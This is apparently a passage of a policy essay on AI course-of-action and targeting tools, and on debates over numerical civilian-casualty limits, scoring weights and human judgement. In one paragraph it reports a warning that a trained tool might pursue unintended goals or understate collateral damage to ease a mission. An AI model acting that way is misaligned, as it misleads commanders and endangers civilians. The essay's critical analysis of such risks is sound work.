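Kwik and colleagues' main argument for the design is transparency. Neural networks could make the predictions, where the law sets few rigid standards, while explicit rules would carry out the legal tests. An inspector could then see which test removed which plan. This would improve on a single opaque score, but the rules would still work on numbers that the annotators had supplied. Kwik and colleagues present the framework in a position paper and did not build or test the system. They concede that some functions, such as telling combatants from civilians, may be very difficult to achieve.

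### A threshold that triggers precautions

Software can also use a threshold to trigger a request for a safer plan. *Collateral Damage Assessment Model for AI System Target Engagement in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) applies this approach only to attacks on an enemy's AI systems. Such an attack might be a cyber operation that also disrupts hospitals on the same network.

Maathuis and Cools's model is an ontology, a structured map of concepts and the relations between them, with logical rules added. Its inputs include the type of AI system, the method of attack, the links to civilian systems, and the expected duration, spread, severity and probability of the harm. They print two rules. The first flags a risk of collateral damage if the target system's data quality scores 0.5 or less and the attack would cause some collateral damage. The second calls for measures to reduce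 the harm if the probability of collateral damage is at least 0.75 and the severity is "Severe".

Maathuis and Cools tried the model on one invented case, in which an attacker plans to use malware against a command system that shares computing infrastructure with civilian emergency services. The data quality is 0.45, the probability of harm is 0.81 and the severity is "Severe", so both rules apply. The model points to a precaution, such as delaying the malware until the civilian systems can be temporarily disconnected.

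The case shows that the rules work as written, but not that 0.5 and 0.75 are the right values, and Maathuis and Cools do not derive either number from data. The second rule would not apply to a severe harm with a probability of 0.74, or to any harm not labelled "Severe", however likely. A worse category such as "catastrophic" would therefore need its own rule. But anyone who reads the rules can spot these gaps, which is the advantage that Maathuis and Cools claim for this kind of model.

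### COA-GPT and its list of actions

A tool can recommend only the actions its designers allow it to propose. COA-GPT, an experimental planner from the US Army's research laboratory, is a well-documented example. Goecks and Waytowich (2024) connected OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, a language model now several generations old, to a military version of the game StarCraft II.

The model received a mission, a description of the terrain, the type and position of every friendly and hostile unit and, in some tests, a map image. The mission was to cross a river by several bridges, "destroy all hostile forces" and seize an objective on the far side. The model had to command each friendly unit either to move to a point on the map, fighting any enemy on the way, or to attack a particular enemy unit. The instructions included short excerpts from doctrine that mentioned defence and retrograde, the military term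 for moving away from the enemy. But neither command let a unit hold its fire or withdraw without fighting the enemies in its path.

After a person had approved a plan, the game simulated it and calculated a score:

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| A friendly unit advances over a bridge | +10 |
| An enemy unit is destroyed | +10 |
| A friendly unit retreats over a bridge it had crossed | −10 |
| A friendly unit is lost | −10 |

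A retreat across a bridge therefore lowered the score as much as the loss of a unit. Trading one friendly unit for one enemy unit left the score unchanged. Civilians did not appear in the list of forces or in the score, so w, as used in the launcher example, was zero. The score applied to finished plans and does not appear in the instructions that Goecks and Waytowich reproduce.

The researchers generated five plans with each version of the tool and simulated each plan ten times. Plans made from text inputs alone scored better on average than those of earlier AI systems, which had needed long training. The best version, which received feedback from a person, scored 3.4 percent below a human expert. The tool produced a first plan in seconds.

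However, COA-GPT lost more friendly units than the other methods. Goecks and Waytowich suggest this was because it gave each unit a single order at the start, while the other methods could adjust their orders throughout the battle. A commander who saw only the total score would have missed the heavier losses. The test also used only one scenario, in which enemy forces held fixed positions or flew a fixed patrol, so it gives little idea of how the tool would perform against an opponent who adapts.

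Later research planners use similar measures. *IFPV* (2026) describes a system of several language-model agents and reports 19.4 percent more mission success and 41.7 percent lower operational cost than a simpler language-model planner. Park, Shim and Kim (2026), two of whom work for South Korea's defence ministry and its defence research agency, propose a design for the whole planning process in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*. Their system would compare plans by probability of success, estimated damage and reliability, and would have to explain its recommendation to the commander. Its early analysis of the battlefield includes hospitals and cultural sites as factors that may influence operations, but they are not among the three criteria for choosing a plan.

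### How a menu can steer a crisis

The list of actions matters even more when the danger is a wider war. Suppose a hostile state's coastal radar is tracking a patrol ship, and a tool offers three plans: destroy the radar, jam it, or send two more ships. The list doesn't include waiting a day or calling the other government. A cautious commander sends the ships because that is the mildest plan listed.

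That decision puts three ships within range of the coastal missiles, so on the next menu, any plan that leaves the missiles in place carries a higher own-loss risk. Under a formula like the one above, this improves the score of a strike on the missile batteries relative to every milder plan. The commander could choose the mildest option on each menu and still end up firing first.

Adding "wait" as an option would not be enough for the tool to recommend it. In the launcher example, waiting has no chance of destroying the launcher, no own-loss risk and no casualties, so it scores zero. Plan C scores 47.5 at any value of w, so waiting can never rank first. For that to change, the goal would have to include something that waiting can achieve, such as keeping a third country out of the war. Someone would then have to estimate how likely each plan was to achieve it, which is much harder than estimating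 whether a bomb will hit a launcher.

A language model can generate its own options, so its designers may not have ruled out waiting or talks. Experiments with simulated crises can test whether it tends to propose them.

### Instructions, data and tests for language models

A language model has no term like w that a reader can find in a formula. Its preferences come from its training, its instructions and the documents it receives. COA-GPT's instructions required each plan to be "acceptable", which they defined as balancing cost and risk with the advantage gained, but they did not define cost. The doctrine excerpts covered forms of manoeuvre, attack and defence, but not the law of war.

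Small changes in wording can redirect a plan. In the COA-GPT tests, the model received one sentence of feedback instructing it to send both friendly aviation units against the enemy's aviation, and another instructing it to split most of the other forces into two groups and move them towards the enemy artillery. The revised plans followed both instructions and scored higher.

A control can also have no effect on the plans, as Vidra and colleagues discovered during development with their setting for how to frame a scenario. After they repaired it, a framing that favoured one side could add a whole category of action to that side's plan. An officer who turned up a setting for civilian protection would likewise need a test to know whether it changed the recommendations.

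Training can introduce goals that nobody intended. Rosen and Anderson-Samways give the example of a tool that learns to prefer low-value targets because they are easy to confirm. They also warn that a model may understate collateral damage if an accurate estimate would complicate the mission. Researchers have observed these types of failure in experiments with advanced models, but their memo does not document a case from military operations.

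The tests that developers use contain weights too. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested twenty language models on mission analysis, the stage at which a staff defines the problem before proposing any plans. Most of the researchers work for Scale AI, which also sells planning software to the US military. Experts wrote ten fictional crises and 1,257 requirements for a good brief. A brief earns 9 points for each critically important finding, 5 for an important one and 2 for a slightly important one. It loses 5 for a detrimental error and 9 for a critical one.

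In one of the benchmark's crisis scenarios, the United States is protecting Cuban civilians while planning for a regime change that nobody has yet approved. A brief earns 5 points for recognising the tension between these aims. By the benchmark's definition, partial credit "must not offset" a critical error. But the score is a weighted sum, so one more critically important finding fully offsets such an error. Only a hard limit, such as failing any brief that contains a critical error, would enforce the definition.

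The best model met 62 percent of the requirements. Across the main group of sixteen models, briefs included 58 percent of the findings that a single document stated outright, but only 33 percent of those that a planner would have to infer. About 60 percent of the failures were omissions, which are harder for a reviewer to catch than errors in the text. The models did worst at identifying what the commander would still need to know before deciding. No planners wrote briefs, so there is no human score for comparison.

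### Ranking, colour and the number of options

Even a well-chosen score can mislead if the display leaves too much out. At w = 2, plan A scores only 1.5 points higher than plan B and has three times the expected casualties. A numbered list ranks them first and second without showing how close their scores are. If the screen has room for only two plans, plan C never appears, and the officer does not learn that an attack with no expected casualties was possible.

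Colour can hide differences in a similar way. Suppose the software shows a casualty estimate in green when it is within the limit and in red when it is above. With a limit of 15, plan A's estimate of 12 casualties and plan C's estimate of 0 both appear in the same green. With a limit of 10, plan A's estimate appears in red, even though the planned attack is the same.

Wood, Robbins and colleagues argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) that the way a system presents its recommendations can lead people to take them for granted. They draw on psychological research into framing effects, in which people make different choices depending on how the same facts are presented. That research supports a general concern about ranked lists, but it does not measure the effect of any particular military display.

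Instead of a single ranking, a tool could show every plan that no other plan beats on all counts. In the example, it would show all three, with their chances of success, risks and casualties side by side. The officer would then have to make the trade-off that is otherwise hidden in w. The list need not be long, since only about two of every eight candidate plans in COA-Bench passed a test of this kind. But comparing plans would take more of the officer's time, and saving time is one of the main purposes of these tools.

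### Tools in service in 2026

The Maven Smart System is the main course-of-action generator known to be in US service. *Beyond Targeting*, from Georgetown's CSET, reports that the US military has adopted Maven and similar tools at combatant command headquarters around the world. In September 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reported a Pentagon official's figure of more than 100,000 users, about twice the number Stanley had given Congress earlier that year.

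Another programme is Thunderforge, a project of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit. Scale AI's advertisement *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster* promises "real-world results" from Thunderforge at the US commands for the Pacific and Europe. The 36 percent is Scale AI's own figure for planning time and does not measure the quality of the plans. Tucker (2026) reported in June on another tool, which relies on AI agents, in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*. The headline describes an aim, so commanders may not be using the tool yet.

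Companies elsewhere sell similar products. In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) list the French company Thales's Anticipe, which combines a wargame with machine learning, and a combat guidance system from the Chinese company StarSee. They say they lack exact information about how the systems they list work internally.

Public sources give user numbers and time savings for some of these tools, but they don't give a scoring formula, weights or hard limits for any of them. Outsiders therefore still cannot tell whether expected civilian casualties lower a plan's rank in Maven, whether the software removes plans that would cause too many casualties, or whether it ever lists waiting as an option.

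Secrecy is part of the reason. Wood and colleagues note that militaries classify many details of such systems, and Park and colleagues write that limited disclosure makes it hard to judge how advanced other countries' planning tools are. An armed force has some grounds for keeping a casualty limit secret, since an enemy who knew the number could place a launcher among just enough civilians to exceed it. The case for keeping the list of goals secret is weaker, because an enemy would learn very little from knowing that civilian harm counts in the ranking without knowing its weight.

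## The case for explicit numerical limits

In every strike decision, someone judges how much harm to civilians is acceptable. Supporters of explicit limits want that amount written down as a number. Inspectors can then compare the number with the strikes that commanders approved, even if both remain secret. Every unit can apply the same limit, and a general who thinks it is too high can lower it with one order. Without a written limit, judgements vary from officer to officer, and there may be no record of how much harm each officer considered acceptable.

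An experiment supports the claim about variation. In *Unreliable protection*, Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues (2020) asked people how much harm to civilians would be legitimate in two wartime scenarios. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, the participants were 289 academic experts from 11 countries, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 US citizens. The experts and officers understood proportionality in the abstract and responded to the relevant facts, but neither group came reasonably close to agreeing on the answers. The safety of the people in the shops beside the launcher might therefore depend on which officer decides, even if every officer is trying to obey the law.

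A shared cut-off would make those two officers' decisions more alike, at least about which strikes to refer upward, but that would not show the number was right. Sulitzeanu-Kenan said the team had hoped experts would supply a coefficient for converting military value into permitted casualties, but the experts could not. Amichai Cohen, a law professor at the same institute, concluded that armies should concentrate on the process before an attack and the investigation after it. Because a cut-off is a rule about process, this is probably the best ground for defending one.

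### A reason to discuss civilian deaths

Sarah Holewinski advised the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff on human rights from 2016 to 2018 and later directed Human Rights Watch's Washington office. In 2021, three years after the Pentagon had dropped the cut-off from its doctrine, she told Defense Daily that such cut-offs were "critical for ensuring that there is some conversation around civilian casualties". Without one or something like it, she said, "you don't have the forcing mechanism to have that conversation".

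She argues mainly that setting a number before a campaign makes senior officers discuss how many casualties they would accept, and for which targets. Without one, they can all promise to take great care without agreeing on anything. Chris Woods, then the director of the monitoring group Airwars, added that people who fight from the air are too removed from the population below and need a check that makes them think about it. He also said there was "strong evidence" that lower cut-offs led to less civilian harm, though he gave no figures.

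The origin of the cut-off complicates this argument. Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force officer, ran the cell that operated Predator drones on 7 October 2001, the first night of the US war in Afghanistan. Gersten says a lawyer at US Central Command stopped a strike on the Taliban leader, Mullah Omar, because Omar was with four unidentified people, who Gersten believed were bodyguards. Several months later, the command held a conference to agree on numerical limits in advance. After that, a general facing four bystanders and a limit of six could go ahead, whatever the lawyers thought.

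By this account, commanders wanted a number partly to shorten the discussion in the minutes before a strike. Holewinski's argument still holds, because the discussion takes place in the months before a campaign instead, when people have time to think. But it is also more abstract then, since nobody yet knows who will be near the target. Commanders later partly compensated by varying the limit by target. Gersten recalled a cut-off of 30 for Osama bin Laden and typically zero for a low-level commander, so the limit took at least some account of military advantage.

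### A limit on who may decide

Geoffrey Corn, formerly the US Army's senior adviser on the law of war, defends cut-offs on narrower grounds. He and Charles Wald, the general whom the lawyer overruled in 2001, wrote *Correcting the Record on the IDF and Lethal Targeting* for The Cipher Brief. They were replying to a December 2024 New York Times report on Israel's decision to raise its casualty limits in Gaza.

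Corn and Wald stress that a threshold does not settle whether a particular attack is proportionate. Its purpose is to move riskier decisions from junior commanders to people with more experience and a wider view of the campaign.

This answers the objection that a cut-off of five is a licence to kill five people. The officer considering the launcher strike has authority to decide, which includes authority to refuse. Corn's position also explains why an order can change the number but not the law. In *Geoffrey Corn Weighs in on Civilian Harm Mitigation*, he contrasts legal obligations with doctrine, which commanders can adjust. A general could halve a cut-off to keep the support of the local population without implying that earlier strikes were illegal.

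However, the same reasoning counts against raising a limit. Suppose a headquarters raises the limit for its junior commanders from 5 expected civilian casualties to 20. Corn and Wald regard such delegation as normal in intense fighting, when officers near the battle must decide quickly, and they see keeping any limit at all as a sign of care. But if civilians are safer when a senior officer reviews a strike with 15 expected casualties, they lose that protection when a junior officer can approve it. Corn and Wald can argue that the speed was worth the loss of protection, but their own account implies that protection was lost.

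### Using AI to find civilians

A cut-off applies only to harm that planners expect. In *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, a study for the research organisation CNA, Lewis and Ilachinski (2022) drew on about 2,000 real incidents. In about half of those in Afghanistan, troops had attacked civilians whom they mistook for a military target. In most of the incidents the researchers reviewed, the people who decided to attack had not anticipated any civilian harm, so even a cut-off of zero would not have prevented those strikes.

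Lewis and Ilachinski therefore propose AI tools for specific tasks. The four that they consider the most promising starting points are:

- warning operators when people or vehicles move into the target area, which operators often miss because they zoom in just before firing;
- comparing the imagery behind a casualty estimate with newer imagery and flagging changes, such as extra vehicles beside a building;
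- warning that the vehicle on the screen is no longer the one that analysts first identified;
- recognising protective symbols such as the red cross and red crescent, which Australian forces have already tried in field experiments.

Tools like these would make a cut-off more useful. Suppose the launcher's officer has a cut-off of 10 and an estimate of four, and the software then detects two minibuses outside the shops. If analysts raise the estimate to 14, the decision goes to a superior. The estimate would have stayed at four without the warning, but the officer could have fired despite the warning if there had been no cut-off.

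Lewis and Ilachinski base their case for numbers on counting the harm that strikes have caused, and do not themselves argue for a cut-off. In the first half of 2005, US forces in Iraq counted more than 500 civilian casualties from shootings at checkpoints and around convoys. They changed their procedures, and the number fell significantly. In Afghanistan, troops gave up warning shots because a few had hurt civilians. Analysis later showed that this had increased the total harm, since drivers had one less warning to stop. In January 2011, CNA analysts noticed that several types of operation were harming civilians more often. They alerted the headquarters, which changed how it operated, and the rates fell.

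CNA was partly judging its own work, and other changes in the war may have contributed. Even so, the warning-shot case is a good argument for keeping records, because a rule that seemed obviously safer turned out to be more dangerous.

The two researchers also considered whether AI could have helped prevent the US drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021, which killed an aid worker and members of a family. The crew thought the aid worker was a suicide bomber. Software might have warned that people were entering the courtyard and paused the attack. A record of civilians' usual movements and activities might have shown that one of the car's stops that day was at a humanitarian organisation. The US military treated visits to suspicious places as evidence of a threat, but had no equivalent process for evidence of innocence.

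The right tools are easier to choose after an accident than before one, and the crew would soon ignore warnings that came too often. Software also needs adequate images. *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict* (Margulies, 2025) cites the Air Force inspector general's finding that a lack of high-resolution video contributed to the Kabul mistake.

### Faster vetting

Other writers make the broader claim that software can search so much material so quickly that planners will find civilians they would otherwise have missed. In *Warriors and War Algorithms* (2020), Thorne, a US Air Force officer, argues that soldiers have a moral duty to minimise the harm they can foresee. AI can help them meet that duty, he argues, because it can help them foresee more harm by identifying targets more reliably and predicting the effects of weapons. RAND's *Bridging Tech and Humanity* (2023)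 describes a training exercise in which a team analysed social media posts, discovered a planned ambush and directed troops away from it. RAND recommends using the same kind of analysis to look for risks to civilians.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes tools that Palantir demonstrated in 2025. One requires operators to search the area around a target for schools, hospitals, housing and similar sites. It always checks the no-strike list, and the customer can add other data, such as the locations of mobile phones. A second tool uses AI to scan reports, photographs and social media posts for signs of civilians, which operators then confirm or reject. A staff could not read all of this material by hand at the speed of a targeting cycle.

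The customer also chooses the search radius and the number of checks, so these tools add further thresholds. With a radius of 200 metres, the software will not report a school 250 metres away. The demonstrations show that the tools can find useful information, but they do not show how often the tools miss people. Even Dorsey (2025), a critic of numerical limits, accepts in *Proportionality under Pressure* that AI tools can help to protect civilians in some cases.

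### The complaint that strict limits let enemies escape

David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who helped direct the air war over Afghanistan in 2001, supports the tools but objects to very strict limits. He told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the four-star head of Central Command had to approve every bomb early in that war. He blames restrictive rules of engagement for the failure to kill Mullah Omar and his associates one night, and suggests that people died as a result.

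The episode is weaker evidence against numerical limits than it first appears. In an earlier interview, reported by Public Radio Tulsa (2016), Deptula said US commanders had decided against dropping a 1,000-pound bomb on the huts Omar had entered, because it might have killed innocent people. They chose a drone with a much smaller missile, but the CIA took control and fired before they expected. The Intercept (2015), reporting on Woods's history of drone warfare, describes conflicting orders among the CIA, the Air Force, Central Command and the White House. Omar's escape therefore had several causes, but a casualty cut-off was not one of them, since Central Command had not yet created one. If Gersten is right, a limit of six would have allowed the strike that the lawyer stopped.

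Deptula's example from Syria is more relevant. In 2015, planners told him that approval for a target could take more than 45 days, because they could not attack some targets unless they were certain that no civilians would be harmed. He told Defense Daily that a zero cut-off "far exceeds the standards of international law" and backfires by lengthening the war, during which a group like the Islamic State can commit more atrocities. He also argues that a ban on strikes expected to kill civilians would reward enemies for hiding among them.

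Deptula is right that the law allows some incidental harm. His argument about longer wars is plausible, but it requires comparing the deaths that the prevented strikes would have caused with the deaths caused by delay. A planner can estimate the first more easily than the second. The delay also depends on how the limit works. Gersten, who served in the same campaign, recalled waking the head of Central Command at night to request a cut-off of 15 and getting permission on the spot. A zero limit that can be lifted by telephone causes much less delay than a demand for certainty.

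This is why people who dislike strict limits can welcome AI. Much of the delay comes from gathering evidence about who is near the target, so software that gathers it faster reduces the delay a strict limit causes. "I embrace them," Deptula said of such tools. Holewinski's and Deptula's arguments both support using this software, but the two hope for different results. Better evidence can prevent a strike if it reveals a family, or allow one if it shows that the building is empty.

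Deptula does not expect to use the tools everywhere. He said US forces in a war with China might face thousands or tens of thousands of targets a day, mostly far from civilians. But a Pentagon official who spoke anonymously to the same magazine warned that speed greatly increases the risk to civilians and that Chinese jamming could send weapons off course.

### What the argument assumes

The case for a numerical limit depends first on estimates that are roughly right, and the dispute over calibration leaves that in doubt. Garlasco distrusted the estimates and so saw little purpose in the cut-off. Woods shared that distrust but drew the opposite conclusion, saying he might have worried less about losing the cut-off if he had trusted the estimates. Each could be right about a different kind of error. Commanders can lower the limit to offset estimates that are consistently too low, but no limit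 will help if analysts miss a family. Estimates also have to be most accurate under the strictest limits, because analysts have to distinguish an empty house from one with a single person inside.

Second, someone has to enforce the limit. Gersten said that when he asked for a higher cut-off, his superior agreed "100 times out of 100". Referral upward may have been a formality. Or Gersten may have called only when he had a strong case and dropped the weaker proposals himself, in which case the limit was working. Telling which is true would require a record of the strikes that officers withdrew or never proposed.

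Another kind of limit would apply after a strike. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary by Brian Hudson, borrows the "error budget" from software engineering, where a team stops releasing new versions once failures exceed an agreed level. Hudson wants credible evidence of grave civilian harm to trigger a temporary suspension of the AI system in similar missions, an independent review and a public explanation. Such a rule would depend on a reliable investigation rather than on the casualty estimate. Someone would also have to define "grave", for which Hudson proposes no number.

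Finally, staffs need time to use what the software finds. Lauren Spink, of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that AI's speed is in tension with the need to assess thoroughly who is near a target. According to the foreword to McAvoy, Rogers and Gillard (2026), *Speed, Scale and Disregard*, a Norwegian Refugee Council report, AI systems can generate targets faster than people can validate them.

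In a hypothetical case, a team has 600 minutes to vet 20 targets, or 30 minutes each, and spends 20 of those 30 minutes searching files. Software cuts the search to 2 minutes, so each target now takes 12. The team gains 18 minutes per target to look for civilians if it still vets 20 targets, but none if its commander asks for 50. Even if the software halved the average harm per strike, two and a half times as many strikes would increase total harm by a quarter.

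A per-strike limit would not prevent that increase, because every strike could fall within it. Supporters of written numbers therefore also have reason to want a minimum time for checking each target and a weekly limit on the total casualties a headquarters may expect to cause without referring the decision to a higher command.

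## The case against reducing excessive harm to a number

A weekly limit on expected casualties would repair a weakness in the cut-off by adding a second number. The legal scholar Jessica Dorsey thinks that the first number was already a mistake. In *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting* (2025), she argues that armed forces have spent decades translating legal and ethical judgements into figures, and that AI decision-support systems extend this habit at greater speed and scale. Her argument has four steps:

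1. Civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit, so no formula can show when harm is excessive.
2. Once commanders have seen a number, it influences their judgement.
3. Staffs then check whether a plan fits the number and stop looking for a safer one.
4. The harm that a command accepts in one targeting cycle becomes the starting point for the next, so the accepted level can rise.

The last three steps could be true even if the first were false. Dorsey objects to using a figure in place of the word "excessive", but none of these steps is an objection to counting casualties. She wants armed forces to measure harm the same way before and after each strike and learn from the differences, much as Lewis has proposed.

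### Comparing without a common unit

*Human/Machine(-Learning) Interactions, Human Agency and the International Humanitarian Law Proportionality Standard* (Woodcock, 2024) distinguishes rules from standards. A speed limit is a rule, which anyone with a measuring device can apply. Proportionality is a standard, closer to a duty to drive carefully, because applying it requires discretion in the circumstances.

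Woodcock concludes that software should not advise commanders on whether an attack is proportionate. A machine-learning model assesses a case by its fit with past data, whereas the law requires commanders to judge each attack on its own terms. Commanders also draw on shared training and experience, which statistics do not capture. Finally, the judgement involves valuing human life, and Woodcock thinks people can do this because they are sentient and mortal. The technical part of this argument is now less convincing than the rest because it relies on research from before today's language models, which can discuss an unfamiliar case and give reasons, though those reasons may be wrong.

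The obvious reply is that commanders already make this comparison. An officer who would approve the launcher strike at four expected casualties and refuse it at twelve has a limit somewhere in between, written or not. Unwritten limits can also depend on factors nobody has examined. In *What I don’t know can hurt you*, Danielson, Conway and Vonasch asked 2,204 participants across five experiments whether a pilot should bomb a dangerous target if doing so would kill a bystander. Few endorsed the bombing when the bystander was an innocent civilian, but more than twice as many did when the bystander's identity was unknown. A written method can at least specify how to count unidentified people. The psychologist Paul Slovic and the law professor Amichai Cohen, both quoted in Quist's *The Problem with Proportionality in War*, warn that gut instinct and emotion can cut short the deliberation these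 decisions require.

Dorsey can accept much of this, because comparing two things does not require a common unit. A judge can find ten years in prison excessive for stealing a loaf of bread without knowing how many loaves equal a year. But Dorsey rejects a single fixed exchange rate for all cases, such as the threshold p in the framework by Kwik and colleagues.

Researchers can express such a comparison in a model. Two years before her article, Woodcock co-wrote *Computational Modelling of the Proportionality Analysis under International Humanitarian Law* (Zurek, Woodcock and colleagues, 2022), which presented a model that weighs expected harm against military advantage. Showing that a model's results are right is harder, because the experts and officers whom Statman and colleagues surveyed did not agree on the answers.

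The first step has the best support of the four, because that survey included military officers. But the survey is also a problem for Dorsey, who wants to rely on trained judgement, which it found to vary widely. A follow-up article, *In Bello Proportionality*, concludes that the disagreement casts serious doubt on experts' ability to give practical guidance. It proposes looking at proportionality through virtue ethics, which starts from a person's character rather than from a rule. Dorsey proposes training commanders by comparing past cases, including the harm expected and the harm that followed. This might bring their judgements closer together, but she offers no test of whether it does.

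### The Hamlet Evaluation System

Dorsey's main historical evidence comes from Vietnam. In January 1967, at the request of the US defense secretary, Robert McNamara, American officials launched the Hamlet Evaluation System to track "pacification", the effort to bring the countryside under the South Vietnamese government's control. Every month, US district advisers rated each hamlet's military, political, economic and social condition. Provincial staff reviewed the ratings and sent them to Saigon, where a computer compiled them.

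Dorsey writes that subjective inputs and manipulated data kept the system from capturing conditions on the ground. She links it to the "McNamara fallacy", the mistake of focusing on what can be measured and treating everything else as irrelevant. Feichtinger (2022), in *Computing Counterinsurgency*, confirms that the system was highly controversial at the time.

An evaluation from the period was more favourable. The US Army hired a company called Simulmatics to check the ratings, and its team began fieldwork in August 1967. In *Hamlet Evaluation System Study*, Pool, Fowler and colleagues (1968) compared the advisers' ratings with those of their own analysts, hamlet chiefs and residents. They found the system reasonably reliable for security trends but less clearly so for economic and social development, and they considered some specific indicators questionable as a guide to any single hamlet.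 They found no sign that advisers inflated their ratings or that ratings rose gradually during an adviser's tour.

The army had paid for the study, but its conclusions were not entirely flattering. *The Dynamics of Violence in Vietnam*, a later statistical analysis of the same data, found that killings of civilians depended on how much territory each side controlled. Such a pattern would be hard to find in ratings that were mostly invented.

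However, Pool and colleagues cautioned that they had tested the ratings' reliability but not their validity. Different observers gave a hamlet similar ratings, but the researchers had no independent measure of pacification to check those ratings against. An adviser and a visiting analyst could both rate a hamlet as secure because neither had noticed who collected taxes there at night.

Even accurate ratings could not have shown how long North Vietnam would keep fighting. According to the military ethicist Neil Renic, American leaders underestimated its will to fight and relied too heavily on irrelevant and often inaccurate statistics. The case is therefore better evidence of the McNamara fallacy than of the manipulation Dorsey alleges. Similarly, a casualty estimate may be roughly right about the people in the shops and still lead a commander to overlook those who would lose their homes or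 livelihoods.

But leaving harm unmeasured does not guarantee that commanders will think harder about it. *Calibrating violence* (Gregory, 2022) recounts that Donald Rumsfeld, the defense secretary in 2001, said it was "next to impossible" to get facts about civilian casualties in Afghanistan. Troops then had little guidance on what to record, and military counts were often incomplete and inaccurate, so commanders had fewer numbers with which to justify their decisions but also knew less about whom they were killing.

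### Anchoring

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first figure one sees, even when later information supports a different one. Dorsey applies this to the targeting cycle, where an analyst's early casualty estimate may still influence the commander at the approval stage, after conditions have changed. A casualty cut-off may also influence how much harm seems acceptable. In her later article, she adds that placing a person at the top of a target list may make them seem more important than the evidence justifies.

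Psychologists have good evidence for anchoring in general. Harris and Speekenbrink (2016), in *Semantic cross-scale numerical anchoring*, call the effect robust and report that an anchor can work even if the judgement is in a different unit. A number of civilians might therefore affect an officer's view of something else, such as the value of a target.

There is also some evidence from one military intelligence organisation, where analysts had to start from the most recent assessment and officers were reluctant to lower an earlier threat rating. If the same thing happens in targeting, commanders may keep overestimating the advantage of striking a launcher that has run out of missiles. But those officers were rating threats, not deciding how many civilian casualties to accept. Dorsey reports no experiment in which commanders judged the same strike with and without a cut-off, so her claim about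 cut-offs is an inference from the general effect.

Whether anchoring raises or lowers an officer's limit also depends on the cut-off. Suppose an officer would accept up to 8 expected casualties to destroy the launcher, and moves halfway towards any cut-off on the screen. A cut-off of 20 raises the officer's limit to 14, but a cut-off of 2 lowers it to 5. Anchoring is therefore an argument against high cut-offs and may be an argument for low ones. Similarly, an early estimate that is too high could make a commander more cautious than the facts require.

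A headquarters could reduce the effect by asking officers to record how much harm they consider acceptable before showing them the cut-off. The records would also show how much the cut-off changes their judgment.

### When a number replaces the search for a safer plan

On Dorsey's reading of the law, commanders should consider proportionality only when some harm remains after they have taken every feasible precaution. She argues that casualty cut-offs reverse this order by making the main question how many casualties are tolerable.

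The worked example of the US method shows how this could happen. With a casualty factor of 0.25, the estimate for the two-floor house was 1 by day and 2 by night. Both were within the cut-off of 5, so the analysts wrote no restriction, although attacking by day would have halved the estimate. The duty to minimise harm is the same whatever the cut-off, but with a cut-off of 1 they would have had to write "day attack only".

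The method's five questions do require analysts to consider a different weapon or method of attack before they estimate casualties, so those who follow it properly have already looked for some safer plans by the time they reach level 5. The method's weakness is that once a plan is within the limit, nobody using the worksheet has a reason to keep looking for a safer one.

Gregory comes closest to providing evidence from military users. He interviewed more than twenty members of the coalition in Afghanistan, including senior commanders and staff who had tracked civilian casualties. General David McKiernan had set up a tracking cell in 2008, and General John Allen added a team in 2011 to study trends and draw tactical lessons. Gregory found that officials used the figures to reduce harm where they could, to rationalise it where they thought it necessary, and to dispute allegations. In his view,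 the counting treated Afghans as a means to military success and helped make the violence more effective.

These counts recorded past casualties and did not limit future ones, so they bear only indirectly on Dorsey's claim, but they do show that the same number can serve both purposes. Gregory's criticism of the motive is fair, but restraint can save civilian lives even when a general's motive is fear of losing local support.

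A weight on expected casualties would make software prefer the day attack, other things being equal, whatever the cut-off. But a weight is the kind of exchange rate that Dorsey rejects in the first step of her argument. A designer who accepts her whole argument can use neither a cut-off nor a weight to decide what is excessive.

In *Technologies of Decision Support and Proportionality in International Humanitarian Law*, Gunneflo and Noll explain why designers find such formulas natural. They argue that AI support and proportionality reasoning both build on cost-benefit analysis, which spread from US law into US warfare and then into the law of war. In Dorsey's summary of their view, targeting becomes an optimisation problem with civilian harm as the cost and military advantage as the benefit.

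They also argue that proportionality has changed from a limited space for discretion within particular rules into a "master norm" that remakes other rules by stealth and helps new technologies count as lawful. This argument is more uncomfortable than Dorsey's, because if lawyers already think in costs and benefits, removing the software would not restore the older kind of judgement. Still, the legal test differs from an optimiser in that it forbids excessive harm but does not require commanders to find the plan with the best ratio of advantage to casualties.

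### Can accepted harm drift upwards?

Dorsey fears that if commanders approve high levels of expected harm in advance, especially for low-ranking targets, those levels will come to seem normal in later targeting cycles. Staffs might then demand less evidence that a target is military.

Suppose a headquarters raises its civilian casualty cut-off from 5 to 10 for one urgent operation. A month later, planners propose 12 for a slightly more important target and describe it as a small increase. A model trained on approved strikes could reinforce this drift, since it would learn the looser standard as normal. Dorsey quotes a 2024 Red Cross report warning that training algorithms on overly permissive targeting rules would bring civilian deaths "at greater speed and on a larger scale".

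This step is the least tested. Dorsey describes a mechanism but gives no series of cut-offs or approvals that rises from one cycle to the next, and the public history is too patchy to provide one. She dates the US cut-offs to 2011, but Gersten's account puts them almost a decade earlier, and she also mentions a reported limit of 30 in the Iraq war that began in 2003. A limit also doesn't have to keep rising. US commanders sometimes set it at zero, and the Pentagon eventually dropped it from its doctrine.

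Unwritten standards can drift too, and they leave no record of the change. The risk of drift is therefore a weak reason to avoid using a number, though it is a good reason to date and review every change to one.

### The Red Cross position

In its observations on *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report it commissioned from the researcher Arthur Holland Michel, the ICRC accepts that people who plan attacks may consider a program's casualty estimate, and notes that they are legally expected to use all available information. But it says people must make the legal determinations, including whether harm would be excessive, and remain responsible for them. Relying on a single program's output for such a decision is unlikely to meet their legal obligation.

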